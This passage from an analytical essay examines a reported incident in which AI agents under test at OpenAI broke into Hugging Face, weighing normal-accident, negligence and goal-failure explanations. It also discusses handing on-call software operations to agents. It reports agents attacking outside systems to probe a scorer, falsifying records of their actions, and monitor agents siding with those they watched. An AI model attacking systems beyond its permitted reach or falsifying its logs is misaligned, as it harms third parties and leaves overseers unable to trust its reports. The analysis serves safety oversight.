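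The incident fits tight coupling even less well. A discovery could spread among the agents within hours, but OpenAI could have suspended the tests at any point and lost only time and computing power. The crew at Three Mile Island could not turn off the heat in the reactor.

*Machine Failing* argues that the Patriot's failure in 1991 was not a "normal accident", despite the system's complexity and tight coupling, because specialists understood the cause and had a correction ready. OpenAI did not fully understand the cause of the break-in, but had a partial remedy. It estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day beforehand. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

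The agents' unexpected cooperation in May and June therefore resembles a system accident more than the break-in does. By July, OpenAI had enough warning to stop. On current evidence, negligence and poorly trained goals explain the break-in better than Perrow's theory, but several facts could change that judgement.

| What investigators might find | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Staff who saw the board had no reasonable way to know that agents might attack outsiders | A normal accident |
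| Managers ignored specific warnings, or resumed testing without evidence that the agents were isolated | Negligence |
| The same models attack outsiders even when their exercises are solvable and ordinary safeguards are on | A failure of goals |
| Similar break-ins happen at companies that investigate every warning promptly | A normal accident or a failure of goals, rather than negligence |

IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* mentions media reports that people had warned OpenAI its approach to training could lead to such incidents. If investigators confirm these reports, the case for negligence will be much stronger. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

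Wijk and colleagues could not settle these questions. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response to the incident, and they could not run further experiments on the research model. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries that could examine the managers' decisions.

### AI agents in software operations

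Companies that run large websites usually keep an engineer "on call" to respond when something breaks. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) argues that giving this job to AI agents means automating a control system, because the agent monitors the software and acts to keep it working.

Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many problems. A controller has to be complex enough to handle the range of situations it may face, and agents are complex enough to attempt almost any repair. But their complexity also makes the whole system harder for people to understand. He expects that agents will eventually meet a fault they cannot fix, try to repair it and make it worse. Engineers who step in then will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

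The software engineer Boris Tane, whom Hochstein quotes, wants agents to investigate each alarm first, fix what they can and call a person only for something new, with the evidence already collected. Tane has founded a company based on this idea, so he has an interest in it, but the potential benefit is real. Suppose a company has 100 faults a month and engineers take 40 minutes to fix each one, or 4,000 minutes in total. If agents fix 95 of them in five minutes each, the other five could take almost 12 hours each without the total exceeding 4,000 minutes. But a single 12-hour failure may do far more harm than many short ones, and engineers who handle five faults a month will be less practised than those who handle 100.

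Tane's plan depends largely on whether agents recognise when to ask for help. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on exercises that seemed impossible. That is a bad sign for the plan, although those agents were attacking software with reduced safeguards, not repairing it. Hochstein gives no example of the accident he predicts either.

A company could call an engineer automatically after ten minutes instead of leaving the decision to the agent, and block the agent from making further changes once the engineer takes over. The block would prevent a struggle like the one at Nagoya, where the pilots pushed against their own autopilot. Rollback tools could also remove a failed repair before the engineer starts, if they restore everything the agent changed. These measures would not keep engineers in practice, so engineers would still need to handle some ordinary faults themselves.

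### Where the older concepts strain

Rushby could test his repaired autopilot model by checking all seven states it could reach. Nobody can list an agent's states this way, because its next action may depend on anything it has read during the task. The message "GO" changed one agent's behaviour as a mode switch would, although nobody had designed such a mode. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, says that a single assessment at the start of a long task is inadequate and that an agent should be reassessed whenever it gains a capability that could change the risk.

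Designers can still list the tools and permissions an agent has. They could use this list to limit what the agent is able to do, although an operator could not use it to predict what the agent will do next. The list would have to include what agents can do together, since these agents did things that one agent probably could not have done alone.

An agent's ability to choose new methods also makes failure harder to define. A valve has failed if it does not do its job, but that test can miss an agent that does its job by a method its designers would have forbidden had they thought of it. Singh and his co-author Samir Passi call this freedom to choose methods "delegated discretion". Leveson's approach copes with it better than Perrow's, because it is based on whether anything enforced the limits on the system rather than on which part broke. But someone still has to specify those limits for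 methods that nobody has imagined.

Automation surprise still applies, since OpenAI's staff clearly did not expect what the agents did. But the agents also misunderstood the system around them. Many already had the answers to their exercises and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not improve the agents' scores. Researchers who study cockpits compare the pilot's understanding with the machine's behaviour, but those who study agents also have to examine what the machine has wrongly inferred about its task.

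An agent's own account can help with this, but it may be wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a false explanation, which they compare to the conflicting gauges at Three Mile Island, can be worse than a plain report that something has failed. They also describe a simulated household robot that explained its failures with about 90 per cent accuracy and helped inexperienced users correct them. Such explanations are useful on average, but a user who has come to trust them may be slow to notice the wrong ones.

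Agents can also alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All the examples they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying.

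Haldar proposes keeping the record of an agent's actions where the agent cannot change it. A flight recorder similarly protects investigators against a pilot's faulty memory. The record would show what the agent did, but investigators would still have to infer why from the agent's own written reasoning.
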